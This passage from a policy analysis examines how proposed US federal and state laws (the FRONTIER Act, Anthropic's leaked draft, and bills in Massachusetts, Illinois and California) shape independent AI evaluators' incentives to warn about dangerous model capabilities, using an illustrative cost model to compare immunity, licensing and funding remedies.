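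Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. A catastrophe here is a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1bn of property.

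An IVO would therefore judge a model's safeguards as well as whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers would set the thresholds themselves, and a model that crossed one could still pass if its safeguards were good enough. The risk counts as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO would raise a false alarm if it reported that adequate safeguards were inadequate. Its equivalent of missing a crossing would be approving safeguards too weak for what the model can do.

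### The duty to refer

If an IVO determines that weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10m a day.

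The 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion, not when it first suspects a danger, so the duty is more like the auditors' than the banks'. An IVO with worrying but incomplete results could keep testing without having to refer anything. It could also decide that a danger is serious but not yet "imminent", a word the bill explains only as "present or impending".

Other parts of the FRONTIER Act make it harder for the IVO to avoid a conclusion. Each regular report must assess the safeguards and list any material weakness the IVO found. The developer then has 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether they are adequate. The IVO can explain that it lacked access to something, but it must still give the opinion. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no right to see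 a draft first, whereas OpenAI has that right with Transluce.

Nothing in the bill expressly protects an IVO that makes a mistaken referral in good faith. However, American courts usually bar defamation claims over statements the law requires, and they would be unlikely to enforce a confidentiality clause against a compulsory report. The developer would also have trouble proving that the IVO caused its losses, because the Secretary decides independently whether to suspend the model. An IVO may also refer lesser violations to the US attorney general, but these referrals are voluntary, so the protection for compulsory statements would probably not apply.

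A developer that challenged a provisional order would learn of the referral, because the Secretary would have to show it all the information behind the order. The developer could then hire another IVO for its next assessment, since the bill lets it choose any licensed one and doesn't restrict switching.

### Losing a licence over a missed crossing

The bill's main penalty for an evaluator's mistake applies to missed crossings. Section 3(c) requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to write rules revoking an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short of the standard. To keep its licence, the IVO must prove that it identified the failure in a report and recommended an adequate fix. It must also prove that the failure happened because the developer did not make that fix, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

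An IVO could lose its licence under this rule without being careless. It might use the best tests available and still miss a hidden ability, or spot the danger but recommend a fix that doesn't work. There is no matching penalty for false alarms. An IVO can also lose its licence for departing from its approved test plan or relying on obsolete methods, but those faults could lead to either a missed danger or a false alarm.

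The threat of losing its licence would deter an IVO from missing crossings more strongly if it had several clients. Suppose each client is worth $5m to the IVO, there is a 10% chance that a client leaves after a warning, and the government discovers a quarter of missed crossings. Any warning then costs the IVO $0.5m on average (k). With one client, its licence is worth $5m, so a missed crossing costs it $1.25m on average (c_m). Leaving lawsuits aside, its cut-off is 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. With four clients, the licence is worth $20m, c_m is $5m, and the cut-off falls to 0.10, the same as the public's. A 1% chance of a $10m suit over a false alarm would raise the cut-offs only slightly, to 0.44 and 0.12.

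The results of this example depend on how often the government discovers missed crossings. If it found only one in 40, even the IVO with four clients would have a cut-off of 1 and never warn. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, and the prospect of these checks might discourage easy approvals more than the wording of the licence rule does. But few companies are big enough to need an IVO, so many IVOs might have only one or two clients.

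Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that IVOs would have to do rigorous work or lose their licences. He also expects developers to avoid IVOs that are slow or expensive. Thorough testing tends to be both, so an IVO would have to weigh the certainty of putting off clients against the risk of losing its licence.

An IVO could try to protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, each with a suggested fix. If something later went wrong, the weakness responsible would probably be on the list. A developer that received 200 warnings would struggle to tell which ones mattered, much as investigators struggle when banks report too many transactions. The requirement that the fix be adequate limits this tactic, because a vague remark that security needs improvement wouldn't protect the IVO.

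The rule also affects whether an IVO admits its own mistakes. If new information shows that an earlier approval is no longer valid, the IVO must report this within seven days. The report can count as identifying the failure, so it might save the IVO's licence if the model has gained new abilities since the assessment. But if the IVO overlooked something in the assessment, the report would be evidence of a deficiency in its own work and could cost it the licence. The IVO would then be tempted to stay silent and hope that nobody else noticed. Knowingly leaving the problem out of a later report would break the bill's ban on material omissions, but the bill sets no fine for this, and the penalty would again be the loss of the licence.

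Evaluators might decide that a licence is not worth this risk, just as the rating agencies refused to accept liability in 2010. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this, because the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If no qualified evaluator wanted a licence, the duty would never begin.

### The liability shield

The bill also gives evaluators a reason to take part by protecting them from most lawsuits over missed crossings. This protection first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reported that the draft included a liability shield for IVOs, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* described IVOs as "immune from claims of loss from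 an AI model they have audited". The summary listed lack of independence, obsolete methods and non-compliance as reasons to revoke a licence, but not missed risks.

The draft already required IVOs to refer imminent catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most criticism of the draft concerned its limits on state AI laws. King recounts that more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against those limits. Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the shorter FRONTIER Act.

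Section 5(q) of the new bill still contains the shield, although the official summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, describes the 72-hour referral and leaves the shield out. The section makes a licensed IVO immune, under federal and state law, from "all claims for loss" that result from or relate to a catastrophic risk that materialises in a model it assessed.

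The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff must show that the IVO meant to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to do more harm than good. Recklessness is not enough, and the proof must be clear and convincing. The plaintiff also cannot demand the IVO's files until a judge has ruled on any early request to dismiss the case.

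Suppose an IVO skips a week of tests to meet a deadline, approves the model, and 200 people die in an attack that the tests would have predicted. Their families could not sue the IVO. If a manager had taken a bribe to hide a bad result, the families might win. A hospital chain that lost $2bn in a cyberattack would have no claim even then, because the exception doesn't cover financial losses.

The shield also seems to stop developers from passing victims' claims on to the IVO. If a developer paid the families and then sued the IVO for carelessly approving the model, section 5(q) would bar the suit because it would be a claim for loss relating to the catastrophe.

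But the shield appears to cover only disasters large enough to meet the bill's definition, so an IVO would be more exposed to lawsuits over a moderate incident than over a catastrophe. If an IVO's carelessness contributed to an attack that injured 30 people, for example, they could still sue under ordinary state law, but they could not if the attack injured 60.

Developers could still sue an IVO over a false alarm, because no catastrophic risk materialises and the developer's loss comes from the warning itself. A correct warning that prevents a disaster is unprotected for the same reason, so a developer could claim that the IVO broke its confidentiality agreement. The shield lowers c_m but does not change c_f or k, which is close to the reverse of one-way immunity. On its own, it would make IVOs less willing to warn.

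The licence rule has the opposite effect and is probably stronger. In the original example, victims' suits added only $0.1m to the cost of a missed crossing, while the threat of losing its licence adds $1.25m for an IVO with one client. The bill would replace a weak private penalty with a potentially strong public one. Its strength would depend largely on the Under Secretary, who might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs were in business.

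Licensing could also change a developer's chances of winning a suit over a false alarm. Each IVO must file a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments. These documents would give courts a standard of good practice, which they now lack. An IVO that followed its plan would have a good defence against a negligence claim, but one that invented a harder test halfway through, as Consumers Union did with the Samurai, might have to explain why the test wasn't in its plan. Even then, a developer would find it hard to prove that the IVO's conclusion was false, because whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is largely a matter of judgement.

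Some evaluators would have neither a licence nor the shield. The bill requires a wider group of developers, with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years, to hire an outside auditor every year. This auditor doesn't need a licence and checks only whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

An IVO's specialist subcontractors are in a less certain position. Under the bill, they "stand in the place of" the IVO and have all its duties, but the immunity is for licensed organisations. A small group that tests only for biological risks could therefore have an IVO's duties and no clear protection from lawsuits by victims.

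### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

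The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which could be well before the assessment ends. Under Anthropic's wording, an evaluator that found a danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

The draft has no licensing system, so an evaluator that missed a crossing would have no licence to lose. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves without meeting any official standard. It quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In the model's terms, k would be high because a developer could easily replace an evaluator that had warned about its AI model, while c_m would increase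 little.

A warning would also have less effect than under the FRONTIER Act. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. This would protect developers from false alarms, but their lawyers would probably attack the evaluator's methods in court, which a small evaluator might find almost as unpleasant as being sued.

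Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes within days. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company would make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators. He also said that the power to halt a model should be guarded against abuse, and that an evaluator's assessment would support the department's request to a court.

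Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the evaluator, which the developer chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, a missed threshold crossing would be especially serious, because the department would have little other evidence to show a judge.

Press accounts of the draft do not describe a liability shield for evaluators. Cimino said the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", which suggests that developers and victims could both still sue under the ordinary rules. But Cimino was discussing the balance between federal and state power, not evaluators in particular. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the draft.

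### Massachusetts

State lawmakers have also tried to influence evaluators in other ways. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) is an amendment that Senator Rush offered on July 23 to a large economic development bill. It can become law only if both chambers pass a version of the bill that includes it. Its evaluation requirement would start on January 1, 2027 at the earliest.

A large developer would have to publish a report on its models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, and have an outside evaluator examine the models at least every 120 days. The evaluator would independently assess each type of risk and state whether it disagreed with any of the developer's claims, including the overall level of risk. It would also judge whether the developer had redacted too much. These duties would make it hard for an evaluator with doubts to publish only a description of its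 tests and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the public version within 30 days of delivering the full report. The lead evaluator would sign the report, which would also list everyone who worked on it. Being named might make staff more careful about missing a threshold crossing, but it might also make them more nervous about raising a false alarm, since Isuzu sued Consumers Union's technical director personally.

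A developer could pay the evaluator at market rates, but could not pay more for a favourable result, such as a bonus for clearing a model. The developer could still hire somebody else four months later, which is the larger threat to an evaluator's income. The amendment partly addresses this by telling the state attorney general to arrange government or pooled funding for evaluators, although lawmakers would have to approve the government money.

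The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators. These would depend partly on an evaluator's "track record of identifying material risks or deficiencies", so a justified warning could improve its rating. If a warning cost an evaluator $0.5m in lost work but the better rating brought in $0.4m, k would fall to $0.1m.

A better rating might not bring in more work, though. Developers choose their evaluators, and a developer that wanted an easy assessment might avoid evaluators known for finding problems. A high rating would be worth more if insurers or large customers required it, or if the pooled funding went to the best-rated evaluators. The ratings could also take account of feedback from developers, who might mark down an evaluator for a warning they disliked.

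Counting the risks an evaluator has found could also be misleading. An evaluator with careful clients will find fewer problems than an equally good one with reckless clients, and may be tempted to exaggerate minor problems. Measuring how often each evaluator was right would be fairer, but the attorney general would rarely know how many threshold crossings an evaluator had missed.

The amendment gives evaluators no immunity for either error. A developer could sue over a false alarm and a victim over a missed crossing, though both would face the same difficulties as under existing law.

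### Illinois and California

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. The governor was expected to sign it in June, and by October Hashim was listing it among the state laws that a federal bill would override. SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits but has no system for licensing the auditors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state therefore cannot revoke an auditor's licence for failing to report that a threshold was crossed. Lawsuits over either error would presumably follow ordinary Illinois law.

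California's SB 813 became law on September 9 as Chapter 179 of 2026. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the final version gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how to select and regulate IVOs, with advice from working groups. Until then, the law does little to change what an evaluator risks by making either error.

An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers instead of evaluators. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

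This presumption would have made a certificate very valuable to developers, as financial rules did for credit ratings. A developer that was refused one would have lost a legal defence as well as good publicity, so it would have had more reason to look for a more lenient certifier. But victims who could not easily win against the developer might have sued the certifier for approving the model. The presumption, which lawmakers later removed, would therefore have raised both k and c_m.

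Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from enforcing their own requirements that developers hire outside auditors, which would probably end the Illinois requirement and block the Massachusetts one. SB 813 might survive because it regulates evaluators and gives tasks to a state agency without placing new duties on developers.

None of these texts, as far as their published terms show, protects an evaluator from a developer's suit over a false alarm made in good faith. They differ much more on missed crossings:

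| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Evaluator who raises a false alarm | Evaluator who misses a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | No protection in the official summary | Immune from claims of loss from a model it audited |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, not enacted | Developer can sue; no specific penalty | Loses its licence unless it identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make; immune from nearly all suits after a catastrophe |
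| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, apparently never introduced | No protection reported; pay cannot depend on the result | No licence to lose; ordinary state liability law apparently still applies |
| Massachusetts S.3224 | Amendment offered on July 23 | Developer can sue; pay cannot depend on the result | Victims can sue; an official rating could count its record of finding risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature in spring 2026; listed among state laws by October | Ordinary state law, presumably | Ordinary state law, presumably; no licence to lose |
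| California SB 813 | Law since September 9; state agency has until 2028 to act | No specific rule yet | No specific rule yet; an early draft protected developers of certified models |

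## One-way immunity and its alternatives compared

One-way immunity would give evaluators the protection that all six of these texts leave out. A clause might read:

> An evaluator is not liable to anyone, under any law or contract, for reporting in good faith that an AI model has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold. This section does not limit liability for a negligent report that a model has not crossed one.

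Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this one-way immunity, but several groups want some legal protection for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators, who have far less money than developers, will decline to evaluate the riskiest models for fear of being sued over an honest finding. Some of those colleagues work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from the protection. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury also calls for more legal protection for outside evaluators, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) proposes safe harbors for good-faith research.

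The second sentence has less obvious support. Brundage and colleagues oppose a "liability gap", which they define as harm for which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. An evaluator could therefore be immune from liability for a missed crossing without creating a gap, as long as victims could still sue the developer. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation both back the FRONTIER Act, which would remove most of an evaluator's liability for missed crossings that end in catastrophe. Their support for the bill doesn't necessarily extend to that provision.

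### Drafting the clause

Lawmakers could limit the immunity to licensed IVOs, but METR, Apollo and Transluce would then have no protection until they obtained licences. A broader clause could cover any organisation that discloses its funding and tests a model under an agreement with the developer. Either version should name employees and subcontractors, because a developer could otherwise sue them instead.

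The immunity clause has to cover tentative findings, such as METR's statement that a crossing was "plausible". It also has to cover the supporting test results, because an evaluator protected only for its conclusions will leave the results out. If a single report declared a crossing for cyberattacks but cleared the model for biological weapons, the immunity would apply only to the first finding.

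Inconclusive reports are the hardest to classify. If they counted as warnings, an evaluator could get immunity for any model by writing that it could not rule out a crossing. If they counted as clearances, an evaluator that lacked the access to reach a conclusion could be liable for saying so. A reasonable compromise would require the evaluator to list what it could not examine and give its best estimate of the probability of a crossing.

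A good-faith standard protects honest but sloppy work, and it gives the developer a reason to demand the evaluation team's private messages. A gross negligence standard would not protect work that fell far below ordinary care, whatever the evaluator believed. A court could judge the level of care mostly from the evaluations themselves, but it would have few established methods to compare them with.

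Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO that acted consistently with the Act and the regulator's rules cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct in a suit over a catastrophe. Lawmakers could extend this protection to false alarms, so that a judge would dismiss the developer's suit once the evaluator showed that it had followed its approved test plan. An evaluator that made a test harder halfway through would lose this protection but could still rely on its good faith.

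The developer shouldn't decide what good faith means. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed legal protection for AI testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), called this the most important condition. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time left the decision to the companies' "sole discretion".

The burden of proof largely determines how much a suit costs the evaluator, even if the evaluator wins. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a false alarm leads to a suit. If the developer must produce specific evidence of bad faith before it can see the evaluator's files, the evaluator might get the case dismissed for $0.5m, which makes c_f $0.1m. If the evaluator has to prove its good faith at trial, it might spend $5m, and c_f would be $1m. With c_m at $0.1m, the cut-off is 0.50 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

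Brundage and colleagues would make the evaluator show that it met the conditions for protection. This would discourage abuse but could bring back much of the expense. The law could instead split the burden by having the evaluator produce its test plan and conflict-of-interest disclosures, which is cheap, and then requiring the developer to prove bad faith.

The clause also has to bar contract claims, because otherwise a developer would sue for breach of confidentiality. But an evaluator shouldn't be free to publish trade secrets along with its warning. The law could bar all contract claims over a confidential report to the government, as it does for banks, and over a public statement that gives only the conclusion and the type of danger. A developer could still sue over the publication of technical details. A developer might demand that an evaluator waive its immunity in return for access,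 so the law would have to void such waivers.

The clause's second sentence creates no new liability. Victims would face the same obstacles as they do now, so c_m would remain small.

### Immunity, licences and lost business

In the base example, the evaluator's expected costs are $2m for a false alarm and $0.1m for a missed crossing, which gives a cut-off of 0.95. These figures and the ones below are illustrative. Suppose immunity reduces c_f to $0.1m, with some cost remaining because a developer can still allege bad faith. The cut-off becomes

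0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50.

The evaluator now declares a crossing whenever it is more likely than not. The public still wants a declaration at 0.10. Suppose the government can also revoke the evaluator's licence over a missed crossing, and that this threat raises c_m to $1m:

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 0.09.

That is almost exactly what the public wants. The threat to the licence would have much less effect without immunity, because the cut-off would then be 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

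These calculations assume that a warning costs the evaluator no business. Now suppose that any declaration, right or wrong, costs it $0.5m in lost work. This is k, and the cut-off is (c_f + k)/(c_f + c_m). With immunity alone, it is

(0.1 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.1) = 3.

A probability can't exceed 1, so the evaluator never declares. Even if it were certain of a crossing, declaring would cost it $0.5m and clearing only $0.1m. (Without immunity the formula gives 1.19. The rise to 3 doesn't mean that immunity makes matters worse, since the evaluator never declares in either case.)

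With both immunity and the threat to its licence, the evaluator's cut-off is

(0.1 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 1) = 0.55.

The evaluator sometimes declares that the threshold has been crossed, but it clears a model that has an even chance of having crossed it. Lowering the probability at which it declares to 0.10 would require either cutting k to about $10,000 or raising c_m to $5.9m.

The assumed $0.5m may be too low. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, roughly five companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so an evaluator that offended one of them would lose about a fifth of its potential clients.

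### Protecting the evaluator in other ways

Two-way immunity would protect the evaluator from suits over both false declarations and missed crossings. If it cut both costs by 95%, their ratio would not change, so the cut-off would stay at 0.95. It could still help by giving other motives more influence. Suppose the staff's dread of missing a crossing adds the equivalent of $0.4m to c_m. The cut-off would then be 0.80 without immunity and 0.20 with two-way immunity.

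If an evaluator can lose its licence, the choice between one-way and two-way immunity barely changes the cut-off. If losing the licence accounts for $0.9m of the $1m cost of a missed crossing, the cut-off is 0.10 under two-way immunity and 0.09 under one-way immunity. Two-way immunity might also attract evaluators who would otherwise refuse the work, as the rating agencies did. Victims' suits would then be worth keeping mainly to compensate victims, and in case the regulator never revokes a licence.

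The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Two-way immunity is open to a similar criticism, especially if lawmakers also shielded developers whose models had passed an assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield for developers in return for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing".

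A developer can offer evaluators some protection without a new law. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that it promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within an agreed scope. They expect the promise to give evaluators less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Such promises are familiar in cybersecurity, where the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations make them to researchers who report flaws. The promise can protect both the report and the testing itself, such as an attempt to get around a company's monitoring.

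If the promise worked as well as immunity, the cut-off would be 0.50. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the promise's limits. An evaluator that follows up an unexpected result may step outside the agreed scope just when it is most likely to find something dangerous. The promise also doesn't stop the developer's customers or business partners from suing, and the developer can leave it out of the next contract.

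Brundage and colleagues want such protections to cover loss of access as well as lawsuits, and suggest that developers promise not to retaliate. This could reduce k, but the promise would be hard to enforce because a developer can decline to rehire an evaluator without giving a reason.

Early dismissal and fee-shifting make a weak suit cheaper to defend while letting a developer with a good case continue. If they disposed of three out of four suits at almost no net cost to the evaluator, c_f would fall to $0.5m and the cut-off to 0.83. A national rule could at least remove the differences between states' anti-SLAPP laws. The FRONTIER Act already delays the exchange of evidence in victims' suits until a judge has ruled on dismissal, and Congress could apply the same rule to developers' suits.

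### Making clearance more costly, or warnings cheaper

Greater liability for clearance would also lower the cut-off for warning. Raising c_m to $18m would bring it to 0.10, but evaluators might then refuse the work. If a warning also cost $0.5m in lost business, the cut-off would rise only to about 0.13. With one-way immunity and no lost business, a c_m of $0.9m would be enough for a cut-off of 0.10.

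Pooled funding can reduce k. Developers or the government would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose who assessed each model, so a developer couldn't punish an evaluator by hiring somebody else. The fund alone would leave the evaluator exposed to lawsuits, with a cut-off of 0.95. Combined with immunity and the threat of losing a licence, it would bring the cut-off back down from 0.55 to 0.09.

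Rotating evaluators might have part of the same effect. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them between reviews, mainly to keep them from becoming too close to a developer. An evaluator that has to give up the next review anyway also has less to lose by issuing a warning now. However, each new team would have to learn the developer's systems, and there may not be enough capable evaluators to rotate.

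Neither arrangement guarantees good access. A developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can answer questions slowly or say that a system is unavailable. The fund would need to come with a legal right to information and someone who can settle disputes about it within days.

The table compares the remedies using the same illustrative figures. "Never" means that the formula gives a cut-off of 1 or more.

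| Remedy | c_f | c_m | Cut-off with no lost business | Cut-off if a warning costs $0.5m in business |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $2m | $0.1m | 0.95 | Never |
| One-way immunity, or an equally strong promise not to sue | $0.1m | $0.1m | 0.50 | Never |
| Licence loss alone | $2m | $1m | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One-way immunity and licence loss | $0.1m | $1m | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Two-way immunity | $0.1m | $0.005m | 0.95 | Never |
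| Two-way immunity and licence loss | $0.1m | $0.905m | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Early dismissal and fee-shifting | $0.5m | $0.1m | 0.83 | Never |
| Much greater liability for clearance | $2m | $18m | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Pooled funding has no row because, if it works, it moves the evaluator from the last column to the one before it.

### Letting a public body decide

The government could also leave the evaluator's incentives alone and give the decision to a public body. The evaluator would report the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and the public body would apply its own cut-off. If the evaluator reported 30%, a public body with a 10% cut-off would treat the threshold as crossed, whereas the evaluator would have cleared the model under its own 50% cut-off. A developer would also struggle to prove a 30% estimate false, because it can be reasonable even if the model has not crossed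 the threshold.

An evaluator afraid of losing a client might still report 5% when it believed 30%. The public body could discourage this by scoring its estimates. Under the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, the penalty is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a crossing and 0 otherwise. An evaluator that believes 30% and reports it expects a penalty of

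0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If the evaluator reports 5% instead, its expected penalty is about 0.27. Whatever the evaluator believes, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. But somebody has to find out later whether the model had crossed the threshold, which may be impossible. The score also has to affect the evaluator's income or licence enough to outweigh losing the client.

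The FRONTIER Act partly relieves IVOs of responsibility, because the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model, but they must still say whether its safeguards are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation favours this division of labour, with specialists doing the assessments while the Commerce Department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent.

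A public body might lack the capacity for the job. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists a new under secretary's duties under the bill, which include writing rules for developers' safety frameworks, overseeing IVOs and setting up channels for reporting incidents. An overworked office might accept whatever the evaluator seemed to favour.

The public body might also hesitate to suspend a model, for the reasons Mashaw gave about officials and enforcement. Publishing the evaluator's probability with the decision would help a little, since an official who ignored a 40% estimate would have to explain why.

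### Too many alarms

An evaluator with little to fear from a false alarm may raise too many. METR, which developers seem unlikely to sue, may already have a cut-off of about 0.50. If immunity reduced METR's loss from a false alarm (c_f) by 95%, its cut-off would fall to about 0.05, half the public's cut-off.

The best cut-off for the public is also uncertain. If a false alarm does 3 units of harm instead of 1, and a missed crossing still does 9, the right cut-off is 0.25. The combination of immunity and licence loss, which looked almost perfect with a cut-off of 0.09, would then produce many declarations that do more harm than good. Regulators might also learn to ignore declarations, as investors seem to have done with some credit downgrades.

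In practice, the risk of losing business would probably limit the number of warnings, at least until a pooled fund removed that risk. A regulator could also revoke the licence of an evaluator whose warnings were wrong far more often than its stated probabilities implied. This would raise c_f a little without letting the developer control the penalty.

A sensible law would also make the first consequence of a warning mild, such as a second test or temporary limits on who can use the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend. Evaluators will therefore make honest mistakes under any liability rule, which is a good reason not to bankrupt them over one or to shut down a model for months because of a single report.

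### Careless work and rivals

Immunity can make evaluators careless, depending on the case. Suppose an extra test costs $50,000 and would settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that evaluators lose no business by giving warnings. If the probability of a crossing is 60%, an evaluator without immunity would clear the model and expect to lose $60,000, so it buys the test. An evaluator with immunity and a licence at stake would declare a crossing and expect to lose $40,000, so it skips the test.

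If the probability is 30%, the result is the opposite. Without immunity, the evaluator clears the model at an expected cost of $30,000 without buying the test. With immunity and a licence at stake, it would declare the threshold crossed at an expected cost of $70,000, so the test is worth buying. Immunity therefore reduces care in some cases and increases it in others.

Setting minimum testing standards and denying immunity for gross negligence are more reliable ways to prevent careless work. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could fine evaluators and withdraw their accreditation. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would catch carelessness whether it led the first auditor to declare a crossing wrongly or to miss one.

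A company could also exploit one-way immunity by funding an evaluator and encouraging it to declare a competitor's model dangerous, knowing that the competitor could not sue. Developers can mostly prevent this now by choosing their own evaluators, but they would lose that defence if an independent body assigned evaluators.

The clause could withhold immunity from evaluators with undisclosed financial ties to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would already require IVOs to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The immunity should also protect only the evaluator, so that a rival that knowingly paid for a false warning could still be sued. Subtler bias would be harder to deal with. An evaluator whose staff have friends at one developer might be harsher on other developers while honestly believing its warnings, and a good-faith test would protect it.

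### A developer with nobody to sue

Developers lose less from evaluators' immunity than it might appear, even when an evaluator's mistake costs a developer a great deal of money, which is when immunity seems most unfair. The developer would struggle to win a suit over the mistake today, and most evaluators couldn't pay large damages anyway. It mainly loses the power to threaten a suit, and it can get better protection from whoever acts on the evaluator's warning.

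The least burdensome protection is to give the developer a chance to correct factual errors before the evaluator finalises its report. Brundage and colleagues support this as long as the developer can't influence the conclusions. They suggest arbitration for disputes that the normal review can't settle, provided it doesn't delay the audit for long.

After a warning, the developer needs a fast appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional suspension, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the developer asked on the first day and won, the order would end within a little over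 five weeks.

The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appointed, would conduct this hearing, so the developer would be appealing to the department that had suspended its model. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the suspension until the Secretary made it final. The developer could then ask a federal court in Washington to overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. At any time, the developer could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days. An independent panel would be fairer, if it could work as quickly.

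Retesting would often be better than a legal argument. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. Suppose an evaluator declares a crossing when its probability is 10%, and a second evaluator then runs a test that detects 90% of real crossings and gives a false alarm for 20% of models that haven't crossed. The second test would clear 73% of the models declared at that probability, and a cleared model would have about a 1.4% chance of having crossed. If the test raised another alarm, the chance would rise to 33%.

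This assumes that the second evaluator makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both used the same tests, they could easily share a blind spot or repeat a false alarm. Somebody other than the developer should choose the second evaluator, because the developer would pick a lenient one. A retest that took longer than the suspension would be of little use, so the evaluators and their access would have to be ready in advance.

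Public funds could compensate for losses that a quick retest doesn't prevent. Schuck's proposal to let people sue the government instead of the police officer relied on the same idea. Similarly, the United States taxes each dose of common vaccines to fund payments to injured people, and limits their suits against manufacturers. A levy on all large AI developers could pay those that lost money through a mistaken suspension, without raising the evaluator's c_f.

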